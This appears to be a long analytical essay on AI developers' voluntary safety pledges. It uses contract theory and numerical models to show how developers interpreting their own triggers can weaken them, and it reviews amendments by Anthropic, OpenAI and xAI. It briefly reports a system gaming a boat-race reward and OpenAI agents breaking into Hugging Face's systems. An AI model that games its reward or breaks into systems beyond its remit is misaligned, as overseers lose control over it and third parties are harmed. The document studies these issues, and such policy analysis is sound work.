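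The experimenters also measured buyers' expectations. Most buyers, including most of those who told the truth, believed that lying would earn them more, because they feared that sellers would challenge an honest report. An honest buyer of a high-quality good earns 35 if he is not challenged, but has a net loss of 25 if he is. A liar earns 60 if he is not challenged and 20 if he is. If sellers challenge nine lies in ten, lying earns 24 on average, so honesty earns more only if the buyer puts the chance of a challenge to an honest report below about 18 percent. The actual rate was under 5 percent, but many buyers evidently expected a much higher one. When the experimenters barred challenges to reports of "high", lying fell sharply.

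Uncertainty about the quality led to more lying. In sessions where buyers and sellers received signals that were correct 95 or 90 percent of the time, the share of buyers who saw a high signal and reported "low" rose by 15 to 25 percentage points and did not fall with experience. Signals that were correct 99 percent of the time led to as much lying as those that were correct 95 percent of the time. Barring challenges to reports of "high" no longer solved the problem.

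Spite can also make the game fail. In the example with values of 14 and 10, a liar who is challenged can refuse the good, which costs him 1 and turns the seller's gain of 15 into a loss of 2. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines provoke people to retaliate against legitimate challenges. They then designed a mechanism that allows for this tendency and achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. The 2018 experimenters had deliberately prevented spite in their sessions with certain information by making a liar give up 45 if he refused the new offer.

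These experiments make it hard to assume that a fine will produce honest reports merely because honesty is the best reply in theory. Such schemes might still work, since the redesigned game did well and companies with lawyers and large sums at stake might calculate better than laboratory subjects.

### From a contract to a one-sided pledge

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this theory to the relationship between designers and AI systems. It treats the reward a designer gives a system as an incomplete contract between the two. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race. A safety framework, by contrast, is a company's promise to the public, and its gaps matter because the company has interests of its own. Such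 a promise also differs from a contract in several ways.

Either party to a contract can refuse a change, so the seller in Hart and Moore's 1988 model gets a higher price only if the buyer agrees to pay it. A developer, however, can raise a threshold without the agreement of the people whom the old threshold protected. Economists debated whether two people can stop themselves from renegotiating a contract that both now dislike, and Maskin and Tirole's solutions do not work for a single promisor. A penalty for secret second contracts works only if there is a second signatory to reveal them. Publishing a framework resembles registering a contract, but registration binds the parties only if some authority refuses to recognize later versions.

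Contracts are also backed by courts. Even the reporting game needs someone to collect the fines and record who announced what. Courts and custom supply terms that the parties never wrote down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas, where the parties do not intend the buyer to pay for rotten peas even though the agreement never mentions rot. A voluntary framework names no court, and a judge would have no past cases from which to take the ordinary meaning of "meaningful counterfactual assistance".

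Maskin and Tirole's objection assumes that both parties learn the facts, so it has little force when the public cannot see the test results. It has more force if a regulator or an outside evaluator sees what the developer sees and can challenge the developer's report. But the 2012 result about small doubts then becomes a serious problem, because an evaluator who spends a few weeks with a model usually knows less about it than the developer does. An evaluator who expects the developer to be honest has good reason to drop a justified suspicion after a reassuring report, and the developer can exploit this.

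*Robustness of Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, partly defends reporting games. It assumes that each player typically knows its own preferences better than anyone else does, and so considers a narrower range of errors than the 2012 proof. This assumption is reasonable when the question is what a good is worth to its buyer. It fits an AI trigger less well because the disputed fact is a danger to other people, which a developer cannot discover by consulting its own preferences.

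Aghion and colleagues also studied a buyer and seller with different information about the good's value, a situation closer to that of a developer and the public. In that case, a contract or game that gives the seller no outside option cannot bring about efficient investment, but one that provides an outside option, for example through ownership of an asset, comes close. If this result carries over to AI safety commitments, the public would gain more from a body that can act without proving anything, for example by withholding permission, than from more elaborate reporting rules.

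The basic claim about residual control applies to pledges as well as contracts. Even without a counterparty, somebody has to decide what happens when proof is missing, and a developer that can amend its own promise has more control than either party to a contract. The distinction between formal and real authority also applies, since it concerns what happens inside a company. Even critics of incomplete-contract theory accept that control matters. In *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin (2002) calls the literature's insights about ownership valuable but disputes its theoretical foundations, and Tirole argued that complete-contract theory can also account for authority and ownership.

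Grossman and Hart's rule for assigning control does not carry over to AI safety commitments, because it maximizes only the joint gains of the parties who sign. It would give control to the side whose investment matters more, probably the developer, which supplies the money and the research. It would not count the deaths of outsiders in an epidemic that a released model helped to start.

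## When the power to interpret a trigger cancels the pledge

Control over a trigger matters most when the developer would rather not pause. Suppose a developer has a finished model and test results that some of its own staff read as crossing the trigger. A short argument then leads to the conclusion that the pledge makes no difference:

1. The developer gains by continuing, because a pause delays revenue and may let a rival overtake it.
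2. The developer decides whether the results meet the trigger.
3. Outsiders cannot prove that this decision was wrong.
4. The developer pays a penalty only if somebody proves a breach.

A developer that interprets its own pledge can decide that the trigger has not fired and continue as it would have without a pledge, with little or no penalty. This is an inference from contract theory, and it does not depend on bad faith. Staff who want to release a model and have two defensible readings of the trigger may sincerely settle on the convenient one.

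Each premise can fail, at least in part. A developer that would itself suffer from a catastrophe may not gain by continuing. A board with its own information may overrule the executives. Outsiders can refute the most strained readings of a trigger, even when its wording is vague. Customers and employees may leave a developer they distrust, even without proof that it broke the pledge. The larger these exceptions are, the more the pledge still constrains the developer.

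If there are no exceptions, the developer's announcement that its model is below the threshold is what economists call cheap talk, a statement that the speaker can make freely and nobody can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who must act on the sender's message. When the two want somewhat different things, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the fact lies in. The receiver can learn more when their interests are closer.

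Suppose a model's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a regulator sets precautions equal to its best estimate of the danger. The developer knows the danger but wants precautions 0.1 lower. If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer that had found 0.5 would report 0.4. The regulator would learn to add 0.1, the developer would lower its reports further, and the regulator could soon no longer rely on exact figures. A coarse report can still be credible. If the developer says only whether the danger is above or below 0.7, the regulator sets precautions at the middle of the reported range, 0.85 or 0.35. A developer that has found 0.75 wants precautions of 0.65, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it truthfully reports that the danger is above 0.7. But if the developer wanted precautions at least 0.25 lower than the danger, the regulator could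 not believe even a coarse report.

A safety pledge is more than talk because the developer also acts, but while outsiders can often see whether it paused, they cannot see whether it should have. A small penalty for misreporting would do little to solve this problem. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds a penalty for misreporting to Crawford and Sobel's model and finds that, as the penalty shrinks, the result comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk.

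### A model with a disputed band

Outsiders can usually prove some breaches. If an AI model had designed a working virus from start to finish, few people would accept that it was below a biological threshold. Outsiders are therefore probably better able to prove a breach when the evidence is stronger. The illustrative formal model below, which uses invented numbers, includes this relationship.

A number *s*, equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, summarizes the developer's evidence of danger. The developer pledges to pause if *s* is 0.6 or more. If it continues when *s* is between 0.6 and 0.8, outsiders can show a breach with a probability of only 0.1, because the evidence is open to more than one reading. If *s* is above 0.8, the probability is 0.8. Continuing is worth 10 to the developer, and the penalty if outsiders show a breach is 30 in the same units.

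In the disputed band between 0.6 and 0.8, the developer's expected penalty for continuing is 0.1 × 30 = 3 and its gain is 10, so it continues. Above 0.8 the expected penalty is 0.8 × 30 = 24, so it pauses. The written trigger is 0.6, but the effective trigger, where the developer would pause, is 0.8. The pledge covers values from 0.6 to 1 but doesn't bind the developer in half of that range.

| Case | Expected penalty in the disputed band | Expected penalty above it | Effective trigger | Covered cases that escape |
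|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 10, penalty 30, band from 0.6 to 0.8 | 3 | 24 | 0.8 | One half |
| Band narrowed to 0.6 to 0.65 | 3 | 24 | 0.65 | One eighth |
| Penalty doubled to 60 | 6 | 48 | 0.8 | One half |
| Gain raised to 30 | 3 | 24 | None | All |

Doubling the penalty does not change the developer's behavior, which is the same for every penalty between 12.5 and 100. Outsiders succeed only one time in ten in the disputed band, so the penalty would have to exceed 100, ten times the gain, to make the developer pause there. Narrowing the band works much better in this model because it moves cases into the region where outsiders mostly succeed.

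When the gain rises to 30, the developer continues even if *s* is 1, so the pledge never binds. This matters because a more capable model is probably also more valuable. If a company fixes its penalty while its products are still modest, the penalty may be too small for the model that reaches the trigger.

The drafters could also set the trigger lower. If they set it at 0.4 and the disputed band still extended 0.2 above it, the developer would pause at 0.6, as the drafters intended. But they would need to know the width of the band beforehand, and the developer would routinely break the pledge as written between 0.4 and 0.6. Outsiders who got used to that might stop objecting to breaches altogether.

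The model leaves out the developer's own stake in safety. Suppose a developer that continues also expects to lose 12 × *s* from accidents. Without a pledge, it would pause once *s* passed about 0.83, because this loss would then exceed the gain of 10. With the pledge, a developer that continues at *s* = 0.6 expects to lose 7.2 from accidents and 3 from the penalty. The total of 10.2 is slightly more than the gain, so it pauses at the written trigger. A weakly enforced pledge can therefore make a developer pause earlier if it is already close to wanting a pause, while having no effect on one that ignores the danger.

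### Enforcement without a court

Somebody has to impose the penalty in this model, and no court enforces a voluntary framework. Many promises between businesses also lack court enforcement. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) cites a newspaper report that even the 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers had important gaps, which informal agreements covered. The paper calls such agreements relational contracts. Unlike formal contracts, they can depend on outcomes that the parties observe but cannot verify. No third party can enforce them, so each side keeps its word only if the future of the relationship is worth more to it than the gain from breaking the agreement.

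In the example of the mine and the power plant, suppose that treating the coal now costs the mine's manager $30,000 every year and adds $50,000 to its value to the plant each time. Without a promise she would not treat it, because she would still get only half of the $50,000. So the plant's owner promises to pay her $40,000 each year for treated coal. He can tell whether she treated it, but no court can.

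Once she has spent the money, he could refuse to pay more than $25,000 and save $15,000. But she would never trust him again, and he would lose his own $10,000 share of the gain in every later year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, $10,000 a year forever is worth $100,000 today, so he pays. If they both knew the mine would close in ten years, however, he would have no reason to pay in the tenth. She would foresee this and not treat the coal that year. He would then have nothing to lose by cheating in the ninth year, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier year, which is why relational contracts need an uncertain end.

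Baker and colleagues state the general condition for a promise that both sides can break. The promise holds if

*temptation to break it ≤ (yearly gain from the relationship − yearly gain from the best alternative) ÷ interest rate.*

The temptation is the largest combined amount that the two sides could gain immediately by breaking their word. The best alternative is whatever they would do once they no longer trusted each other.

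Applying this to a safety pledge is again an inference. Even if nobody can ever fine the developer that gains 10 by continuing, trust may still be valuable to it, because some customers prefer a careful supplier, some researchers prefer a careful employer, and officials may leave it more freedom. The table assumes that the developer is 2 a year better off with this trust than it would be after a breach, and that the interest rate is 10 percent.

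| Case | Value today of the trust it risks | Gain from continuing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust lasts indefinitely | 20 | 10 | Keeps the pledge |
| Larger prize | 20 | 30 | Breaks it |
| Each year, a 10 percent chance that trust stops mattering | 9 | 10 | Breaks it |
| Each year, a 20 percent chance that trust stops mattering | 5.3 | 10 | Breaks it |
| Outsiders notice only three breaches in ten | 6 | 10 | Breaks it |
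| Trust is worth only 0.5 a year more than the alternative | 5 | 10 | Breaks it |

The result depends on how long the developer expects trust to matter. A 10 percent chance each year that trust will stop mattering cuts the value of trust by more than half. A developer could think this chance much higher if it believed that whoever leads over the next few years will dominate the market afterwards and no longer need anyone's good opinion. Such a developer would have little reason to protect its reputation when its models became most dangerous.

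The table has a row about noticing breaches because the public, unlike the plant's owner, usually cannot see whether the other side kept its word. Reputation can enforce a pledge even when the facts cannot be verified, but somebody who can withdraw trust must be able to observe them. Employees are best placed to notice a breach, and a developer that depends on a few hundred scarce researchers may fear their departure more than public criticism.

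The last row concerns what happens after a breach. If the other developers are no more careful, customers gain nothing by leaving, and most will probably stay. Baker and colleagues found that a good enough alternative can make a valuable relational contract impossible, because the parties have too little to lose. They had similarly shown in 1994 that a fairly effective formal contract can destroy an informal one that would have worked better. So a weak legal rule could in principle undermine a pledge that reputation was supporting, if customers and staff felt that the law now protected them well enough.

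Outsiders who rely on impressions also risk treating honest developers unfairly. Jonathan Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) shows that when the parties can judge performance only subjectively, the best agreement ends the relationship after poor performance. But poor performance can result from bad luck, so to deter developers from twisting their triggers, outsiders would sometimes have to abandon an honest one whose tests merely looked bad. Forgiving doubtful cases would weaken the deterrent.

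Reputation can mislead, too. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012), by Marina Halac, examines an employer who privately knows how well she could do without the relationship. If she has the bargaining power, she wants to exaggerate how much she depends on it so that her promises look credible, and then break them. By the same logic, a developer that expected to need public trust for only another year would want to appear to need it for decades. A long record of kept promises is therefore reassuring only if the developer would have gained a lot by breaking them at the time.

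### Why some discretion can be worth having

Discretion can let a developer escape a pledge, but a rule that leaves no discretion also gives wrong results. Suppose a framework required a pause whenever a model scored above a fixed mark on a biology exam. The developer would have to pause even if its testers knew that the model had merely memorized the questions, and the public would lose the benefits of the model without becoming any safer. The same rule could let through a dangerous model that happened to score below the mark.

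Whether to allow discretion therefore depends on how much more the developer knows than outsiders, and how strongly it is tempted to misuse what it knows. An example with invented numbers shows how the two interact. Each new model needs a safety review of between 0 and 20 weeks, with every length equally likely, and only the developer knows the right length. Because it loses sales while it waits, the developer always prefers a review 4 weeks shorter than the right one, or no review if the right one is under 4 weeks. The harm from a wrong choice is the square of the error in weeks, so a review that is 3 weeks too short does 9 units of harm.

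| Arrangement | Average cost if the developer wants 4 weeks too few | Average cost if it wants 12 weeks too few |
|---|---|---|
| Every review lasts 10 weeks | 33 | 33 |
| The developer chooses freely | 14 | 86 |
| The developer chooses freely above the best minimum | 12 (minimum of 4 weeks) | 33 (minimum of 10 weeks) |

With the weaker temptation, free choice is much better than the fixed rule, and a 4-week minimum improves it slightly. With the stronger temptation, free choice is far worse. The best minimum is then 10 weeks, and the developer always chooses exactly that, so the arrangement is equivalent to the fixed rule.

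Economists have proved more general versions of this result for central banks and for people who save too little. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) modeled a central bank that privately observes the state of the economy in each period. Some states justify higher inflation, but the bank is tempted to claim repeatedly that it is in one of them, because unexpected inflation boosts output. They found that, for a broad class of economies, society does best by setting a cap on inflation. The bank chooses freely below the cap, and above some cutoff state it chooses the cap itself. The cap falls as the temptation grows relative to the importance of the bank's private information. It is best to give the bank no discretion when the temptation is severe and its private information is unimportant.

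Athey and colleagues used "discretion" to mean a central bank's freedom in ordinary times. They excluded opt-out clauses for rare and exotic events, since everyone agrees that these are necessary. They also pointed out that if the bank has no special knowledge, society can work out the best policy as easily as the bank can and gains nothing by leaving the choice to it.

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), Amador, Werning and Angeletos studied a person who plans to save but will be tempted to spend. The person also expects some genuine need for money and must decide in advance which choices to rule out. Because outsiders cannot verify the need, a contract cannot allow for it, so the person has to trade protection from temptation against room to respond to real needs. For many distributions of needs, the best solution is a minimum level of savings, with free choice above it. The minimum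 rises with the strength of the temptation.

A numerical example illustrates their explanation for the minimum. Suppose a normal need counts as 1, the greatest possible need is 1.5, and temptation makes every need feel 25 percent larger. Someone with a need of 1.3 then behaves as if it were about 1.63. No genuine need is that large, so the person's planning self has no reason to allow this much spending in any circumstances. The same applies to everyone with a need above 1.2. Amador and colleagues showed that the minimum should also restrict some people just below this point. They suggested that the result could support spending caps for governments, because citizens value public spending but the administration in power values it even more.

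A simple limit is the best arrangement only if needs are distributed in a certain way. Otherwise, more complicated schemes do better. *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, by Ambrus and Egorov, corrects two of the 2006 results and shows that the best scheme can include "money burning", a loss that the person suffers and nobody else gains from, even for those with the greatest need. Adding an escape clause with a penalty to a limit may therefore sometimes be worthwhile.

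Athey and colleagues assumed that each period's state is independent of the last. A central bank may have a calm year after a turbulent one, but an AI developer whose latest model looks dangerous will probably find that the next one does too. In 2014, Halac and Yared studied government budgets with persistent shocks and found that the best rule depends on what has happened before. It is unclear what this implies for AI, but a limit that ignores a developer's past results probably wastes information.

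All of these limits apply to something outsiders can check, which most safety triggers do not. Anyone can look up the inflation rate, and a bank can refuse a withdrawal that would take savings below the minimum. The private information is only about whether a choice is wise. In the numerical model of a pledge, the developer has free choice below 0.8 and a binding limit above it, but no one chose 0.8, which is just the point where proof becomes possible. A drafter who followed the economists would let the developer interpret ambiguous evidence within limits set on something visible, such as a release date.

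How tight the limits should be depends partly on how much a developer knows. Its staff know whether the testers tried hard and whether a model had seen the questions before. They know much less about what a criminal could do with the model, as the laboratory trial with novices showed, and may know little more about this than anyone else. The temptation to interpret a trigger in the developer's favor can also be very large. In the theory, limited private knowledge and strong temptation both favor tight limits. The main argument against them is that outsiders who write the limits in advance know even less about the models that will exist three years later, so they could set a tight limit in the wrong place.

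Limits also need penalties, and the available ones may be weak. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) models a government that can break any budget rule and faces only penalties of limited size. Under a condition on the distribution of shocks, the best rule is a deficit limit with the largest feasible penalty for any breach, however small. The best rule allows breaches in extreme circumstances only if penalties are weak and such circumstances are rare. If no outsider enforces the rule, the penalty is a period of overspending, which also harms society. In AI, the equivalent might be that other developers respond to one developer's breach by dropping their own pledges for a while. This would punish the first developer, since its rivals would no longer hold back, but much of the harm would fall on the public.

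### Voluntary commitments in a model of an AI race

The choice between strict rules and freedom also appears in models of competing developers. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulates a race in which voluntary commitments backed by sanctions do better than sanctions on everyone.

In the model, two teams at a time compete to finish a project of about 100 steps. At each step, a team either follows safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and works faster (1.5 times as fast in the main example). The first team to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. A team that skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained, and the risk rises with each step at which it skips them. The simulation has a population of 100 players, who tend to copy the strategies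 of more successful players and occasionally try something new.

The risk of disaster divides the possible races into three zones. In the main example, if a team that always skips precautions has less than about a 33 percent chance of disaster, skipping them is better for both the team and the players as a group. If the chance is above about 78 percent, players learn to follow precautions anyway. In between, the group would be better off if everyone followed them, but most players learn to skip them.

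Punishing all careless teams helps in the middle zone but discourages risk-taking in the low-risk zone, where the group benefits from it. Regulators may not know in advance which zone a new technology is in. Han and colleagues therefore let the teams choose whether to commit to precautions before they start. The commitment takes effect only if both teams agree. If a team commits and then skips precautions, its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A rival that does this also loses some speed. A team that declines to commit faces no punishment, but teams that would have committed also skip precautions when racing against it.

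With this option, open risk-taking dominates where the risk is low. Where the risk is moderate, the most successful strategy is to commit, follow the precautions and punish partners who cheat. Where it is high, most players are safe without a commitment, so the option changes nothing. Punishment alone discourages risk-taking where the risk is low. The commitment option does not, and it also reduces careless behavior where the risk is moderate. The results were similar when an institution did the punishing. But when punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheater, some players who committed and then cheated survived. Han and colleagues concluded that an effective way to punish violators is essential, and suggested that damage to a player's public reputation might work.

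The paper's conclusion suits safety pledges less well than its title suggests, because a disaster in its model destroys only the careless team's winnings. "Better for the group" therefore leaves out everyone who is not in the race. Players who risk only their own prize may accept a one-in-three chance of disaster, but accepting those odds would be absurd if the disaster were an epidemic.

The model also assumes that when a developer cheats by skipping precautions, its partner or the institution always sees this and can punish it at the next step. It therefore leaves out disputes over whether a precaution was due. In an actual race, a developer accused of skipping a precaution could reply that its trigger had not fired, so it owed no precaution yet. Han and colleagues expect legal contracts to secure compliance with safety agreements, but a court could help only if it could tell whether the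 trigger had fired.

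## How AI developers have used their discretion

The public record of safety pledges runs from Anthropic's first policy in September 2023 to the weeks after the company listed its shares in November 2026. It includes only published texts, announced decisions, missed dates and lapses that developers admitted. If a developer read an ambiguous result in its own favor and kept the result private, the case would not appear in the record. If outsiders notice one breach in ten, as the numerical model assumes for the disputed band, there is a 59 percent chance (0.9 to the fifth power) that they would notice none of five breaches. The record is therefore fair evidence of how developers use their discretion, but it provides very little evidence of how often they abuse it.

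In the visible cases, developers used their own judgment to decide whether a trigger had been met, whether their safeguards were good enough, and how the pledge itself was worded. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, partly because it keeps a public log of changes to its policy, so a developer that published less would appear to have used less discretion.

### A trigger for research done by AI

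If AI systems speed up AI research, every other dangerous ability may arrive sooner than the safeguards against it. In 2023 Anthropic had a trigger for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help, but none for models that could speed up AI research. In October 2024 it demoted the self-copying trigger to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more tests, and added a threshold for AI research, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In March 2025 it split the AI research threshold in two. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute.

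On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but said that confidently ruling out that threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0, with a trigger based on the pace of AI progress. It has since revised that trigger twice, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and version 3.4. The changelogs for the versions in between list no change to it.

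| Version | Wording of the trigger |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (24 February 2026) | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year |
| 3.1 (2 April 2026) | Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and if the trend continues it "could" bring even greater acceleration |
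| 3.4 (8 July 2026) | As in 3.1, but the pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has observed, over at least three model generations, without significant AI contributions. Continuing the trend must seem "likely" to bring even greater acceleration |

In versions 3.1 and 3.4, the trigger is also met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

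In the April revision, Anthropic resolved the ambiguity in the word "progress" by defining it as progress in AI capabilities rather than researchers' productivity. This is the more demanding reading, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, effective compute ordinarily grows ninefold in a year, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms. Doubling that rate means two years of progress in one, or 81-fold growth.

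The July revision made the trigger harder to meet. Suppose, using invented numbers, that progress on some index of AI capabilities would have slowed to 10 points a year without AI's help, and that the fastest sustained pace before AI helped was 15. Under version 3.1 the trigger is met at 20 points a year, and under version 3.4 at 30, so a developer progressing at 24 points a year would have met it in June but not in July. Anthropic wanted to exclude cases in which progress is steady or slowing and AI only offsets something else that is slowing it, since the trend might then continue. It intended the trigger to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI at a quickening pace, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

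That reason is defensible. The new comparison is also easier to audit, because a company's records show how fast it progressed in the past, whereas nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help. Still, the company narrowed a trigger it would have to act on while it was approaching that trigger.

Anthropic also applies the trigger. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer's duties include "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

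### Four statements in sixteen days

In autumn 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors in a prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared successive versions of the prospectus with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report published with the model.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
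| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had occurred |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had missed such an acceleration in the past. It "may imminently meet" the threshold but had not designated any current model as exceeding it |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | It did not consider that this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
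| 10 November | Second amendment | It had determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible because they concern different things. In the system card, Anthropic assessed one model, which it thought was not close to replacing all its researchers. In the prospectus, it assessed the pace of improvement from one model to the next, and its policy lets it count expected as well as observed progress. Anthropic could therefore expect later models to double the pace even though Mythos 5.2 had not.

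Developers have a good reason to let expectations count toward a trigger. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators". By the time test scores show that models are improving faster, the research that produced those models is over, so a safeguard triggered by the scores will come late.

A trigger based on expectations is harder for outsiders to check than one based on results. Outsiders could see from the filings that Anthropic had changed its position, but they could not test the forecast because the company did not identify the future models, the acceleration it expected from them or the date. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. Even METR, which had read an unredacted version of Anthropic's August analysis, could not pass on the company's forecasts for future models, because Anthropic had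 redacted them as information that might help other developers move faster. A reviewer who had the forecasts could have judged whether they were reasonable, but nobody could have proved them wrong on the day Anthropic made them.

### What followed from the determination

Meeting the threshold did not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Under version 3.4, the company's own plan at this point is to pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development and search them for threats, assess its models' alignment systematically, improve its testing of safeguards, and publish reports that at least one outsider reviews. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. The policy also makes much more demanding recommendations, for example that a developer make a strong argument that not even its own chief executive could use its AI to cause a catastrophe.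 Anthropic addresses these to the whole industry and "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

One of Anthropic's duties depends on how it reads its own definitions. It must submit a heavily redacted Risk Report to outside reviewers if the report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the AI research threshold. Anthropic had just concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. On a literal reading, the company could meet the threshold without having any model that requires the review. This is an inference from the wording, and Anthropic may well not rely on that reading, because its plan for the threshold includes outside review.

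Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it was still evaluating the implications and would report further. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relayed a TechCrunch story about the 2 November amendment, the company was considering another update to its policy to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January so that it could improve its security and alignment work. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, objected that outsiders had only Anthropic's word for the original date and for the work that would justify ending the delay.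 Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its original prospectus, two weeks before it declared the threshold met, so that determination probably did not cause the delay. The critic accepted that Anthropic had postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Anthropic declared its own trigger met in November, when a developer that wanted to avoid its pledge could have stayed silent. This seems to count against the argument that control over a trigger cancels the pledge, but the admission had few consequences for Anthropic because the policy did not require a pause, and hiding the fact from investors might have harmed the company. The event may also have been partly good news for shareholders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the original prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan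 is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Such a company may be tempted to deny that AI is speeding up its research, but it may also gain from telling investors that this is happening and telling everyone else that it remains under control.

### Astra and the adequacy of safeguards

OpenAI's case began with a similar concession, but its framework required a much stronger response to the trigger. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

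On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached this level, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Later that month it disclosed that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run of that type until 28 August. On 1 September it placed Astra at the Critical level, and two days later it began a staged release. The version for general customers refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers.

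A company that considered its framework empty would probably not have made these sacrifices. But it is hard to tell how much the framework caused them. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that might have led to a pause without any pledge. The order of events doesn't settle the matter either. Training resumed four days before OpenAI formally declared that Astra was Critical. If the company had specified adequate safeguards by the time training resumed, it had kept its promise. If it had not, it could still argue that the promise did not yet apply because it had not determined that Astra was Critical.

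The promise is also easier to satisfy than the word "halt" suggests, because the company writes the specification and judges through its own internal review whether the safeguards are good enough. Nobody outside could reject them. OpenAI was also applying a rule it had already decided to replace.

OpenAI's defence would be that it followed its own process and limited the dangerous abilities to people it had vetted. That may have been the right decision. Outsiders could confirm that the public version refuses certain requests, but they could not confirm that the refusals would hold up against a determined attacker, for the same reasons that adequacy is unverifiable in general.

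### Rewriting the promise

Developers use their discretion most visibly when they amend a published pledge, because readers can compare the two versions. Anthropic's first amendments dealt with small matters. After its policy's first year, the company reviewed its own compliance and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. In one domain, its tests were not designed to provide the required sixfold safety margin. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model try several times and counting the best answer.

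Anthropic could find these lapses because the terms were precise. In October 2024 it loosened most of those terms. It extended the testing interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one had forced staff to test often rather than well, and it replaced the sixfold margin with a general requirement because nobody could confidently predict how large a margin was needed. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, since the best tests kept changing, and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Each change had a sensible reason, but each also removed a specific commitment that readers could have held the company to.

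On 31 March 2025 Anthropic dropped a more important commitment. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so the public would not have to trust it to write a good rule once it already had a dangerous model. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels and that the promise therefore added needless complexity. It undertook instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In May it activated ASL-3, its third safety level, for the first time. Under the old wording it would have needed tests for the fourth level by then.

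The change was easy to miss because Anthropic's public updates page described the new commitment to reconsider thresholds without mentioning the one it had abandoned. Anthropic did state in the policy document's changelog that it had decided not to keep the old commitment.

On 14 May 2025, the same month ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic also narrowed the security that the level requires. The earlier list of threats to protect against excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the biological threat involves many people using a model without its protections, and that they would be more likely to get such access through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft. It added that few employees could steal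 a model.

The argument is open to doubt, because one thief who posted the weights online would give everyone the same access. But the timing matters more than the merits. Anthropic lost nothing by keeping the standard strict while it applied only to future models, and revised it just before it would have had to comply. Hart and Moore's buyer would have asked for something in return for such a change, whereas Anthropic needed only its own board's approval.

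Other developers have fewer recorded amendments, although they may just document fewer of their changes. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised one within three months. It missed the deadline, which the watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out, and published the framework in August. Outsiders could detect this breach without access to the company because the promise contained a date, but the breach had no visible consequence.

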